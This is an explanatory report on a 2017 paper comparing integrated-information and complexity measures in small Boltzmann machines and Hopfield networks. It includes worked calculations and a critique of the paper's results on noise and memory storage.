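# Kanwal, Grochow and Ay on integrated information and complexity in Boltzmann machines

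## The question the paper asked and the network it used

Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017), in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*, computed four measures of complexity on the same small neural networks to see whether the measures agree. Each measure quantifies the old idea that a complex system is more than the sum of its parts. A rise in a single measure could come from the system or from the choice of formula, and computing several measures on one system helps to distinguish these causes, at least for that system. One of the four is a version of integrated information, a quantity best known from a theory of consciousness, so the comparison also bears on arguments about whether a machine could be conscious.

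Shalizi (1999), in *Complexity Measures*, a web notebook that he still updates, sorts most measures of complexity into two families. The first derives from Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. No algorithm can compute that length in general, and random strings score highest, so it measures randomness more than structure. The second uses Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with probabilities and uncertainty. Kanwal and colleagues adopt this division and stay within the second family. Shalizi is scathing about the field. He complains that a new measure appears every few months, that usually nobody can compute it for anything of interest, and that it is almost never related to any other variable. Kanwal and colleagues answer part of this complaint in their 2017 paper by computing their measures and plotting them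 against the level of noise in a network. Only their last experiment, on memory, bears on whether the measures are related to what a network can do.

The work began in an undergraduate research programme at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico, and continued at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates 2015* page, students that year had two weeks of tutorials, then worked on an individual project with a mentor, and finished with a short talk and a paper. Joshua Grochow and Nihat Ay proposed the research. Maxinder Kanwal, of the University of California, Berkeley, did most of it and was mainly responsible for the writing. The journal *Entropy* published the paper on 3 July 2017. Ay had a stake in the comparison because he had proposed one of the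 four measures, total information flow, in 2001, though the paper openly discusses that measure's faults.

The paper's background includes integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness proposed in 2004 by Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. IIT holds that consciousness is integrated information and that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a causal whole. Φ (phi) measures that degree. The theory covers any physical system, so in principle Φ would determine whether an animal, a machine or a human brain is conscious. Kanwal and colleagues make no claim about whether any machine is conscious. They mention Tononi's measures in one sentence, but do not examine them. The quantity they write as Φ_G, geometric integrated information, comes from the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari and is not the Φ that IIT defines.

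### Uncertainty in bits

All four measures combine a few quantities from information theory, which can be introduced with a single node. Suppose the node is on half the time and off the other half, and at each time step keeps its value with probability 0.9. Let X be its value now and X′ its value one step later.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The logarithm has base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. This node has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. A node that was on 90% of the time would have an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because guessing "on" would usually be right.

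Conditional entropy, H(X′|X), is the average uncertainty about X′ that remains once X is known. Whatever the node's present value, its two possible next values have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; X′) = H(X′) − H(X′|X) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The node's present value therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. This mutual information would be 0 bits if a fresh coin toss set the node's value at every step, and 1 bit if the value never changed.

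The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities. It gives the information lost when one set, Q, stands in for the true set, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

If a fair coin replaces the node's 90–10 rule, the loss is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information. The two match because, of all the stand-ins that ignore the node's past, the fair coin is the closest to this node, and it loses exactly the information that the past provides. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. People often call it a distance, though a little loosely, because swapping P and Q can change its value. In this example, the swap gives 0.74 bits.

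### One step and the long run

For a network of several nodes, X is the state of all the nodes together and X′ is their state one step later. A table of probabilities P(x, x′), with one entry for every pair of states, completely describes the transition from X to X′. Measuring anything about that transition also requires knowing how often the network is in each state before the step.

Kanwal and colleagues use the stationary distribution, the set of probabilities that one further step leaves unchanged:

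p(x′) = Σ p(x) P(x, x′)

The single node shows how a system gets there. If it starts on, the probability that it is on is 0.9 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and it keeps falling towards 0.5, where a further step would leave it unchanged. Once a network has reached this condition, every step is statistically the same, so a single transition can represent the network's whole behaviour. However, the resulting numbers are long-run averages and don't describe any one state the network passes through.

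The KL divergence extends to transitions by averaging over the stationary distribution:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) Σ P(x, x′) log₂ [P(x, x′) / Q(x, x′)]

The paper interprets this formula as the information lost per step when the stand-in replaces the true network. If both run for n steps, the divergence between their complete histories, divided by n, approaches the formula's value as n grows, because the part due to different starting points shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Kanwal, Grochow and Ay use this to make "more than the sum of its parts" precise for two of their measures. Each is the number of bits lost per step when the network is replaced by the closest stand-in whose whole is just the sum of its parts. The two measures differ in which stand-ins fit that description, and that choice is open to argument.

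### The Boltzmann machine

The test system is a Boltzmann machine, a neural network in which every node receives input from every node, itself included. Each of the N nodes has the value +1 or −1. The weight w_ji sets how strongly node j influences node i. A positive weight pushes node i towards the value that node j has now, and a negative weight pushes it towards the opposite value. The rule for the next step is

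Pr(X′_i = +1 | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β Σ_j w_ji X_j))

Node i adds up its weighted inputs, and the larger the sum, the more likely the node is to take the value +1. All nodes update at the same time. Given the present state, each node's next value is random and independent of the others, so the probability of any particular next state is the product of N separate probabilities. A network of five nodes, the size used in the paper's four-way comparison, has 32 possible states and 1,024 transition probabilities, few enough for a computer to calculate them all instead of estimating them from samples.

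In machine learning, "Boltzmann machine" usually refers to a slightly different network, in which the weights between two nodes are equal in both directions and one node updates at a time. The paper's version has a separate weight for each direction.

The paper gives the rule twice, and the two versions conflict. The form above is Equation 18. Equation 15, as printed, has an extra minus sign, which would make a node with strongly positive input tend towards −1, whereas the surrounding text says it tends towards +1. The slip is harmless because it amounts to reversing the sign of every weight, which flips every node's next value. The rule treats +1 and −1 alike, so a state and its mirror image are equally common in the long run, and the flip doesn't change the stationary distribution. The four measures also don't depend on which of a node's two values is labelled +1. Kanwal and colleagues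 point out the same symmetry when they note that weights between −1 and 0 give the same results as weights between 0 and 1.

The remaining symbol, β, is the inverse temperature, and it controls the noise. At β = 0 the inputs drop out of the formula and every node has even odds of +1 or −1. All 32 states of a five-node network are then equally likely, and the present carries no information about the future. As β grows, the inputs count for more. In the limit of infinite β, a node with positive total input always goes to +1 and one with negative total input to −1, so the network is deterministic. The authors suggest thinking of the noise as everything that affects whether a neuron fires other than its synaptic inputs, such as random fluctuations in neurotransmitter release.

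The smallest network is one node connected to itself with a weight of 1. The node in the earlier examples, which has a 0.9 chance of keeping its value, is this network with β at about 1.1.

| β | Chance of keeping its value | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
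| towards infinity | towards 1 | towards 0 | towards 1 |

At any finite β, every state can follow every other, even if rarely, so there is exactly one stationary distribution. In the deterministic limit, the stationary distribution may not be unique. For example, if a node always copies itself, its initial probabilities never change, so every distribution is stationary and anyone computing a measure must first choose one.

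### What a good measure should do as the noise changes

As β rises from zero, a network goes from complete randomness to complete determinism. Complexity researchers had long expected complexity to be near zero at both ends and to peak somewhere between them. Their reasoning was that a rigid crystal never changes and a random gas is unpredictable, yet neither seems complex. The physicist James Crutchfield mockingly called this idea "humpology", and his slides in *Complex Systems Theory?* (2003) label the three regions "Boredom", "Delight" and "Confusion".

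Mutual information fails this test in the table above. It rises steadily towards 1 bit as the node freezes, because a node that never changes is perfectly predictable. This is a reason to compare the whole network with its parts rather than measure only how well the whole predicts itself. In a frozen network, each node's current state perfectly predicts its own future, so the whole adds nothing.

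It is unclear how far this expectation can be relied on. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, report that many researchers treat the two zeros, at complete order and complete randomness, as axioms, and that some treat them as the only requirements for a complexity measure. Without assuming a hump between them, they plotted an established measure, the amount of information that a system's past shares with its future, against randomness for a wide range of mathematical systems, including cellular automata, models of magnets and Markov chains. They found no universal curve, and the plots for different systems differed even in their general shape.

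A hump is also easy to produce. Multiplying any measure of disorder that runs from 0 to 1 by one minus itself gives a product that is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. *Comment on “Simple Measure for Complexity”* makes this objection to a formula by Shiner and colleagues, which satisfies the "one-hump criterion" but gives the same value to any two systems with equal disorder, however different their structure. A hump is therefore weak evidence that a measure captures complexity, though the lack of one still needs explaining. Kanwal and colleagues use humpology in roughly this way, as an intuition to compare their curves with, and their own results lead them to qualify it.

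Kanwal, Grochow and Ay ran two kinds of experiment. To compare the four measures, they drew the weights at random, from between 0 and 1 or from between −1 and 1, held them fixed, and varied β. These networks did not learn or perform any task. In the second experiment, a network learned by storing more and more patterns in its weights, but the authors tracked only total information flow. They chose it because it has an explicit formula whose properties they could prove, and they left the same analysis of Φ_G to later work. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether the four measures would agree about a network while it learns.

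## The four measures and the dispute over how to cut a system

All four measures compare a network with its nodes taken individually. Two subtract one amount of information from another, and the other two measure the distance from the network to a substitute whose nodes no longer influence each other. The measures disagree even for a network of two nodes, which is small enough to follow every step of the calculation.

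### Two measures that subtract

Multi-information (MI) is the oldest of the four. The psychologist William McGill proposed it in 1954:

MI = Σ H(X_v) − H(X)

Here H(X_v) is the entropy of a single node v, H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, and the sum runs over the nodes. If the nodes are independent, their entropies add up to that of the whole and MI is 0. If two nodes behave like fair coins but always match, each has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair, so MI is 1 bit. MI describes a single moment and ignores how the network changes. Two matching nodes can have an MI of 1 bit whether they never change or a new coin toss resets them both at every step.

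Synergistic information (SI) brings in time. It takes the information that the network's present state carries about its next state, and subtracts what each node's present value says about that node's own next value:

SI = I(X; X′) − Σ I(X_v; X′_v)

Kanwal and colleagues credit this measure to Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*. Its weakness is that it can be negative. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, gives the simplest case, two perfectly correlated bits that never change. The pair's present state gives 1 bit of information about its future. Each bit alone gives that same 1 bit, so it is subtracted twice and SI is 1 − 2 = −1.

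A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, read SI as a balance between synergy (what only the whole can predict) and redundancy (what several parts predict equally well). A positive value then shows that the whole predicts better than the parts, but a value of zero or below doesn't show that synergy is absent, because redundancy may be offsetting it. This reading makes SI interpretable, but a net balance is a poor measure of how integrated a network is.

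### Two measures that use a stand-in network

Ay's total information flow (IF) starts from a set of split models. In each of these models, a node's next value depends only on its own present value:

Q(x, x′) = Π Q_v(x_v, x′_v)

IF is the smallest KL divergence from the real network to any model in this set. The search for the minimum has a simple answer. The closest split model gives each node the same odds that an observer would find by watching that node alone in the real network. The divergence then becomes

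IF = Σ H(X′_v | X_v) − H(X′ | X)

This is the extra uncertainty about the next state when each node is predicted from its own past alone. In a Boltzmann machine the formula simplifies further. The nodes update independently once the present state is fixed, so H(X′|X) is itself a sum over nodes, and

IF = Σ [H(X′_v | X_v) − H(X′_v | X)]

Each bracket measures how much the other nodes' present values help predict node v, beyond what node v's own value already provides. So in this kind of network, IF measures only the influence that nodes have on each other.

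Geometric integrated information (Φ_G) comes from Amari's 2016 textbook on information geometry. It uses a larger set of split models:

Q(x, x′) = exp[Σ f_v(x_v, x′_v) + g(x′)] / Z(x)

The functions f_v link each node to its own past, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new part, g, can be any function of the whole next state, which allows the nodes' next values to be correlated. Diagrams show it as an "undirected edge", a line without an arrowhead, between the next states.

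Removing g gives the split models used to define IF. Removing the f_v instead gives models in which the present has no effect on the next state, and the distance to the nearest of those is the mutual information I. Amari's set contains both kinds of model, so its nearest member is at least as close as the nearest of either kind. Φ_G is therefore never larger than IF or I.

However, Φ_G has no explicit formula. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, show that the nearest split model must match the real network in the probabilities of its present states, in the probabilities of its next states, and in how each node's next value depends on its present one. Kanwal and colleagues found this model by iterative scaling, which starts from a rough table of probabilities and rescales the entries to match each requirement in turn, repeating the cycle until the table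 stops changing. They write that nobody had computed Φ_G for a concrete system before.

### How the measures are related

Three of the four are tied together by an exact identity. For each node, H(X′_v|X_v) = H(X′_v) − I(X_v; X′_v), and likewise for the whole network. Substituting both into the formula for IF gives

IF = [Σ H(X′_v) − H(X′)] + [I(X; X′) − Σ I(X_v; X′_v)]

The first bracket is the multi-information of the next state. Under the stationary distribution this equals MI. The second bracket is SI. Hence

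IF = SI + MI

Mediano and colleagues give the general form, which holds for any division of a system into parts, and explain why two such similar measures exist. An earlier version of Φ, which David Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008, assumed that all past states are equally likely. Under that assumption, the nodes' past values are independent, so their multi-information is 0 and the SI-type and IF-type formulas give the same number. Adam Barrett and Anil Seth later replaced the assumption with the observed probabilities of a system's states, so that the measure would work on recorded data. The two formulas then became separate measures, which differ by exactly the correlation between the nodes.

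Subtracting I from both sides of the identity gives

IF − I = MI − Σ I(X_v; X′_v)

IF therefore exceeds the mutual information whenever the nodes are more correlated with each other than they are, in total, with their own pasts.

### A network of two nodes

Suppose that two nodes receive input from themselves and from each other, and that all four weights equal w. When both nodes have the same value, their inputs reinforce each other, and each node keeps that value with probability

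q = 1 / (1 + exp(−4βw))

When the values differ, the inputs cancel and each node tosses a fair coin.

When q = 0.9, nodes that agree now also agree at the next step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and nodes that disagree now agree at the next step with probability 0.5. In the long run they agree 73.5% of the time. The two nodes have 1 bit of entropy each and 1.834 bits together, so MI is 0.166. Knowing the present state reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 1.834 to 1.219 bits, so I is 0.615. Each node keeps its value with probability 0.735 × 0.9 + 0.265 × 0.5 = 0.794. Its present value therefore gives 0.266 bits about its next value, and the total for both nodes is 0.533. SI is 0.615 − 0.533 = 0.082, and IF is 0.082 + 0.166 = 0.248.

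The table repeats this for other noise levels. The values were calculated for this report from the formulas above and do not come from the 2017 paper.

| q | βw | MI | SI | IF | Φ_G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.124 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.767 | −0.623 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 1.002 |
| towards 1 | towards infinity | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

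Between q = 0.9 and q = 0.99, MI more than quadruples while the other three fall. As the noise drops, the network therefore becomes more complex as measured by MI but less complex as measured by IF. This happens because the nodes end up locked together on one value (last row), which is the strongest possible correlation under MI. IF and Φ_G fall to 0, as expected for a frozen network. SI is at its lowest because the whole and each part predict the same single bit.

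IF and Φ_G rise and fall together here, but they differ in size, and the dispute is about that difference. At q = 0.99, Φ_G is well under half of IF.

### Should mutual information be a ceiling?

In *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015) require that a measure of integrated information never be negative and never exceed the information generated by the whole system, which they take to be the mutual information between past and present. They reason that integrated information is what the whole has beyond its parts, and because the parts cannot contribute a negative amount, this excess cannot be larger than the total. SI can be negative, and IF can exceed the mutual information.

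Their example of the second failure is a pair of units that receive correlated noise from outside and have no connections, not even to themselves. No information passes from one moment to the next, so I is 0. But IF is positive and grows as the noise becomes more correlated.

The simplest example is an outside coin toss that sets both nodes to the same value at every step. Each node's past doesn't help predict its future, so each node has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the pair also has only 1 bit. IF is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, although the nodes never influence each other. Φ_G is 0, because g can reproduce the correlation. Tegmark, who discusses nearly the same example, thinks it debatable whether this should count as integration. The same information flows into both parts and links them, but no information flows between them.

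Kanwal and colleagues accept that g is there to keep outside influences from counting as integration, but object that a Boltzmann machine has no such influences. Each node has its own noise, so the next values are correlated only because the nodes respond to the same present state. The extra edge in a split model with g can still account for this internal causation as if it were a correlation from outside.

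In the two-node network at q = 0.9, a node that is on stays on with probability 0.90 if the other node is on, and 0.50 if it is off. In the nearest split model for IF, the probability is 0.79 in both cases, so the other node has no influence. In the nearest split model for Φ_G, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.69. This model cuts the direct link between the nodes, but each node still depends on its own past, and g ties the two next values together, so some influence gets through indirectly. Φ_G therefore misses 0.248 − 0.160 = 0.088 bits of cross-influence, about a third of the total.

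Amari and colleagues found the same defect in networks with continuous values. The nearest split model in those networks still has non-zero weights between different units, and they conclude that this measure does not purely quantify causal influence. Both sides therefore object to how Φ_G cuts the system, but they disagree about the ceiling.

Kanwal and colleagues then question the ceiling because the models that define I contain the same extra edge. If the edge can hide internal causation, I is not the total of the causal influences within the network, and there is no obvious reason for IF to stay below it, and it often doesn't. In a two-node example with β = 1, node 1 receives a weight of 0.5 from itself and 1 from node 2, while node 2 receives −1 from node 1 and −0.5 from itself. The pair tends to cycle through its four states. The correlation between the nodes (MI) is 0.029 bits, but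 their own pasts predict only 0.010 bits in total. IF is 0.762 bits and I is 0.743, a small excess that outside noise cannot explain.

The ceiling has a defence that does not rely on outside noise. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, consider two nodes whose four present states are equally likely. Both nodes then move to the same next value, which is 1 if their present values differ and 0 if they match. Neither node can predict anything from its own value, so cutting the links costs each of them 1 bit. That makes 2 bits, but the whole system carries only 1 bit about its next state. Oizumi and colleagues use this case against adding up the separate influences between nodes, and IF also comes to 2 bits here. (A Boltzmann machine can't compute this rule in one step, but the arithmetic is the same.)

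Whether 2 is the wrong answer depends on what the measure is for. Only one bit of information exists, but it reaches two nodes. Counting it twice is a mistake if the aim is to measure how much information the whole has beyond its parts. It seems fair if the aim is to measure the effect of the links between nodes, since removing them leaves two nodes unpredictable. The ceiling follows naturally from the first aim but has little support under the second.

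### Known and unknown outside influences

Carlotta Langer and Ay returned to the dispute in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020). They partly defend the ceiling, although Ay had co-written the objection to it. Their answer depends on what is known about the system's surroundings.

They begin with systems like the shared coin, in which the past has no influence on the next state. A measure of integration across time should be 0 for all of them. If the measure is defined as a distance to a set of split models, every such system must therefore belong to the set. But the distance from any network to the nearest of these systems is I, so the measure cannot exceed I for any network, including those with no outside influences. With one fixed set of split models, a measure cannot be 0 for the shared coin and also equal the full cross-influence in every Boltzmann machine.

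Langer and Ay therefore recommend different measures for different situations. If an unknown common outside influence may exist, it is reasonable to require that a measure not exceed I. If there is no such influence, IF is a sound choice even when it exceeds I, because it measures only the cross-influences. The networks in the 2017 paper have no common outside influence by construction.

For the first case they propose a new measure, causal information integration (Φ_CII). Its split models replace the edge g with an explicit hidden cause, W, that can act on all the nodes at once:

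Q(x, x′) = p(x) Σ_w Q(w) Π Q_v(x′_v | x_v, w)

The sum runs over the possible values of W. Each node responds to its own past and to W, and W is independent of the network's present state. Unlike g, W therefore cannot carry information from one node's past to another node's future. Φ_CII is 0 for the shared coin because W can be the coin. Φ_CII also never exceeds the ceiling.

Φ_CII can still be too low. Langer and Ay prove that it never exceeds the true cross-influence, which could be calculated if W were visible. When no outside cause exists, the true value is IF, but the nearest split model may still include a W that explains part of the internal causation. Φ_CII also has no explicit formula, and the algorithm that computes it can settle on a split model that is not the nearest one.

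### Same names, different measures

The literature reuses its symbols, and two of the overlaps can easily mislead. Oizumi and colleagues also call their preferred measure "geometric integrated information" and write it Φ_G, but it is not the Φ_G that Kanwal and colleagues computed. Its split models only require that each node's next value, taken alone, depend on that node's own past:

Q(x′_v | x) = Q(x′_v | x_v)

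The next values may be correlated in any way as long as this holds. Langer and Ay call this measure Φ_CIS, because a set of conditional independence statements defines it. It never exceeds the ceiling and, unlike Amari's version, removes the influence of other nodes on each node's odds. Langer and Ay object that no causal diagram corresponds to its split models. In some of these models, one node's next value acts directly on another's, which cutting links in a network could not produce.

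The abbreviation SI can also be confusing. In Langer and Ay's Φ_SI, it stands for "stochastic interaction" rather than synergistic information. Stochastic interaction is the same measure as IF.

| Measure | Symbols in other papers |
|---|---|
| SI | Φ in Mediano and colleagues; φ^B in Tegmark |
| IF | Φ_SI in Langer and Ay; Φ_FS in Amari and colleagues; φ^M in Tegmark |
| Φ_G as Kanwal and colleagues use it | Φ_G in Langer and Ay; Φ_DS in Amari and colleagues |
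| Φ_CIS | Φ_G in Oizumi and colleagues, Mediano and colleagues and Amari and colleagues |

Papers that use the same symbol can also get different values because they divide the system differently. Kanwal and colleagues always separate a network into single nodes. Tegmark divides a system into two parts and searches for the division that gives the lowest value, which he calls the "cruelest cut". Two nodes can be divided in only one way, so both methods make the same cut. But five nodes can be divided into two parts in fifteen ways, and the lowest of those values may be very different from the value for five separate nodes.

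## What the measures did in random networks and during learning

In five-node networks whose weights all have the same sign, the measures differ in much the same ways as they did with two nodes. Mixing positive and negative weights makes them differ in new ways.

### Weights of one sign

Kanwal and colleagues drew all 25 weights of a five-node network at random between 0 and 1, raised β from 0 to 1.4, and averaged the curves over 100 such networks. IF and Φ_G rise from zero, peak and then fall. MI only rises, and SI becomes negative. The mutual information stays above both IF and Φ_G, so the dispute over the upper bound does not affect these results.

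The states these networks settle into explain the curves. If all weights are positive and all nodes are at +1, each node receives positive input and tends to stay at +1. Likewise, if all nodes are at −1, they tend to stay there. In either state, a typical node's input has magnitude 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so by β = 1.4 its chance of flipping is about 0.1% per step. As β grows further, the network spends almost all its time in these two states, half in each.

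Each node then has 1 bit of entropy, but so does the whole network, because any one node reveals all the others. For N nodes,

MI → N − 1

As in the two-node network, the whole and each node predict the same single bit, which SI now subtracts N times:

SI → 1 − N = −(N − 1)

With five nodes, MI tends to 4 bits and SI to −4. These cancel in the identity IF = SI + MI, so IF tends to 0, which forces Φ_G to 0 as well. The rise in MI and the fall in SI both reflect agreement between the nodes, and both get larger as the network grows. A frozen network of 1,000 nodes would have an MI of 999 bits while holding only one bit of information.

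### Weights of both signs

When the weights range from −1 to 1, nodes can excite some of their neighbours and inhibit others. Kanwal and colleagues report that about half of these networks behave as before and the rest do not. They plot three individual networks, with β running up to 7:

- In one, IF climbs throughout while Φ_G falls to zero. Anyone asking whether the network becomes more complex as the noise drops would get opposite answers from the two measures.
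- In another, all four measures level off at values other than zero.
- In the last, IF and Φ_G both rise and fall, but IF exceeds the mutual information.

The paper gives neither the weights of these networks nor a count of how often each pattern appeared, so the plots show that these patterns can occur but not how common they are.

Langer and Ay later ran the same kind of network and did report their weights. In their three-node example, Φ_G starts to fall near β = 1.1 while IF and the mutual information are still rising. In their five-node example, IF exceeds the mutual information.

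The printed weights are enough to work out by hand what each network does in the deterministic limit. In the three-node network, every starting state leads to a cycle in which all three nodes flip at every step. Each node's state then perfectly predicts its next state, so IF must eventually return to 0 as well, although the two measures peak at different points in this network.

In the five-node network, all 32 starting states lead to the same cycle of four states:

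| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | − | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | + |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | − | − |

Every node spends two steps at +1 and then two at −1. A node at +1 is therefore equally likely to be at +1 or −1 next, so its current value doesn't help predict its next one. But the state of the whole network determines its next state exactly. IF is 5 bits, the most possible for five nodes. The mutual information is only 2 bits, because the network uses four states. Φ_G is also 2 bits, because the nearest split model draws the next state at random from those four.

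The next table compares the deterministic limits, in bits. The values come from the weights and formulas, not from either paper's plots.

| Network | Long-run behaviour | MI | SI | IF | Φ_G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nodes, positive weights | Frozen at all + or all − | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three nodes, mixed weights | All nodes flip at every step | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five nodes, mixed weights | Four-state cycle | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

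### Is a cycling network frozen?

A complexity above zero in a fully deterministic network goes against humpology, the expectation that complexity vanishes at complete order. Kanwal and colleagues revise this expectation, arguing that the counterpart of a rigid crystal is a network that stays in whatever state it starts in, and that a network that keeps cycling isn't frozen just because it is predictable. They think the value in the deterministic limit should depend on how rich the network's final behaviour is, for example on how many cycles it has and how long they are.

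They offered this explanation after seeing the curves, which is a reason for caution, but the explanation isn't arbitrary. The split models behind IF and Φ_G include the network in which every node copies itself, so a score of 0 for a frozen network follows from the definitions. The definitions don't require 0 for every cycle. An older paper, *Statistical Measures of Complexity*, makes a similar distinction. It criticises a measure that gives 0 to every periodic pattern and contrasts it with excess entropy, the information that a system's past shares with its future. Excess entropy is log₂ P for a pattern of period P, so it is 0 only when the period is 1. For the four-state cycle it is 2 bits, the same as the mutual information.

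The appeal to richness is less convincing. The three-node network cycles forever but has an IF of 0, because each node flips regardless of the others. The five-node network reaches the maximum while using only four of its 32 states. IF depends on how much predicting each node's value requires knowing the values of the others, which the number and length of the cycles don't reliably indicate.

The revision also makes humpology a weaker test. If a measure is allowed to take any value when a deterministic network cycles, only its values in frozen networks can still count against it at the ordered end. MI fails even this weaker test because it is 4 bits in the frozen five-node network.

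### Storing memories

The other experiment used Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of memory. Such a network stores patterns, for instance small black-and-white images with one node per pixel. Given a damaged version of a stored image, it should move step by step to the original and stay there. Hopfield described this as a descent in energy:

E = −½ Σ w_ij X_i X_j

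The energy is low when nodes joined by positive weights agree and nodes joined by negative weights disagree. Storing a pattern means choosing weights that put the pattern at the bottom of a valley. Kanwal and colleagues used Hebb's rule, which sets each weight to an average over the T stored patterns:

w_ij = (1/T) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

Here ξ_i is the value of node i in a pattern, +1 or −1. The weight between two nodes is positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they mostly disagree. Researchers often use this rule to model learning in the brain, because each weight depends only on the two nodes it connects and a new pattern can be added without going back to the old ones.

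The experiment stored random patterns one after another in a nine-node network, updating all nodes at the same time, and tracked IF over 100 trials. On average, IF rose as the number of patterns grew. Both the average and the spread between trials appeared larger at β = 1 than at β = 0.5, so the average is a less accurate estimate for any individual network when the noise is low.

Part of the rise in IF comes from its low starting point. With one stored pattern, every node receives strong input towards its value in that pattern. At β = 0.5, the chance that a node leaves that value is roughly 1 in 8,000 per step, so the network is practically frozen in the pattern or its mirror image, and IF is close to 0. Further patterns push nodes towards conflicting values, so IF can grow.

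But the rise can't continue indefinitely at a fixed noise level. A weight between two different nodes is an average of T values of +1 or −1, so for random patterns its typical size shrinks as 1/√T. If the network stored all 512 possible nine-bit patterns, these weights would be exactly zero, and so would IF.

A rising IF also doesn't mean better memory. A Hopfield network can store only a limited number of patterns before they become unstable and false ones appear. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) puts the limit for Hebb's rule at about 0.14 patterns per node. That is between one and two patterns for nine nodes, although the figure describes large networks and is only a rough guide here. Most of the rise in IF therefore probably happened in networks that were already overloaded.

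The same paper identifies a quantity that does follow recall. It is a redundancy, the information about a node's output that is shared by the node's input from the rest of the network and the correct value in the stored pattern. This redundancy is high below the storage limit and drops sharply as recall fails. Calculating it requires knowing which pattern the network should recall, whereas calculating IF requires only the network's own transitions.

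### Complexity capacity

A deterministic network can have many stationary distributions, and any mixture of them is also stationary. To settle on one value, Kanwal and colleagues define the complexity capacity as the largest IF that any of them gives:

C_cap = max IF(p), over all stationary distributions p

Kanwal, Grochow and Ay prove that IF is concave in the distribution p when the transition probabilities are fixed, so a mixture of two distributions has an IF at least as high as the weighted average of their separate values. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a search that keeps moving uphill will find the highest IF.

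In networks of nine and twelve nodes, again averaged over 100 trials, the capacity rose with the number of patterns and approached N bits, the highest possible value. It approached this limit more gradually in the larger network. Kanwal, Grochow and Ay interpret this as each node storing a full bit, with all of that information flowing through the network at every step.

Hebb's rule as printed, however, gives every node a weight of 1 to itself, because ξ_i × ξ_i is always 1. Designers generally avoid such self-connections, according to *Hopfield Networks in Non-volatile Memory* (2026), but the 2017 paper doesn't specify whether its networks included them. If they were included, the other weights shrink as patterns are added while the self-weights stay at 1, so each node increasingly copies itself and IF approaches 0.

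In a deterministic network, self-weights have this effect from the first pattern. *Synthesis of Hopfield Neural Network* (2026) restates a known result: a network with symmetric weights that updates all its nodes at once ends in either a stable state or a cycle of two states. Hebb's rule with self-weights rules out the cycles. For any numbers y_1 to y_N,

Σ w_ij y_i y_j = (1/T) Σ (Σ_i ξ_i y_i)² ≥ 0

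where the outer sum on the right runs over the stored patterns. Suppose that the network alternated between states a and b. Every node in b would have the sign of its input from a, and every node in a the sign of its input from b. Putting y = a − b into the formula then gives a value of at most 0. Since the value can't be negative, it must be exactly 0, and this happens only if a and b give every node the same input. But in that case both lead to the same next state, so the network can't alternate between them.

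Only stable states remain, and in a stable state every node copies its own previous value. The complexity capacity is therefore 0, however many patterns the network stores, so Hebb's rule as printed cannot produce the reported rise towards N bits.

Without self-weights, a network can cycle between states. In a network of 12 nodes with one stored pattern, for example, the pattern and its mirror image are stable. But a state that matches the pattern at exactly six nodes gives every node an input opposite to its current value, so all 12 nodes flip, then flip back at the next step.

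Neither behaviour alone has any IF, because a node that always stays or always flips is predictable from its own past. If the two are mixed equally, a node's value can't be used to predict whether it will stay or flip. Each node then contributes 1 bit, and IF reaches its maximum of 12. Yet the mixture contains only four states, so the network carries just 2 bits from one step to the next. No single run mixes the two behaviours, so the 12 bits arise from uncertainty about where the network started.

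This example makes it hard to interpret the capacity as stored information. A memory with only stable patterns would have a capacity of 0, and the high value here depends on a cycle that recalls nothing. The 12-node network also reaches its maximum after a single pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual climb, so the paper's exact set-up remains unclear.

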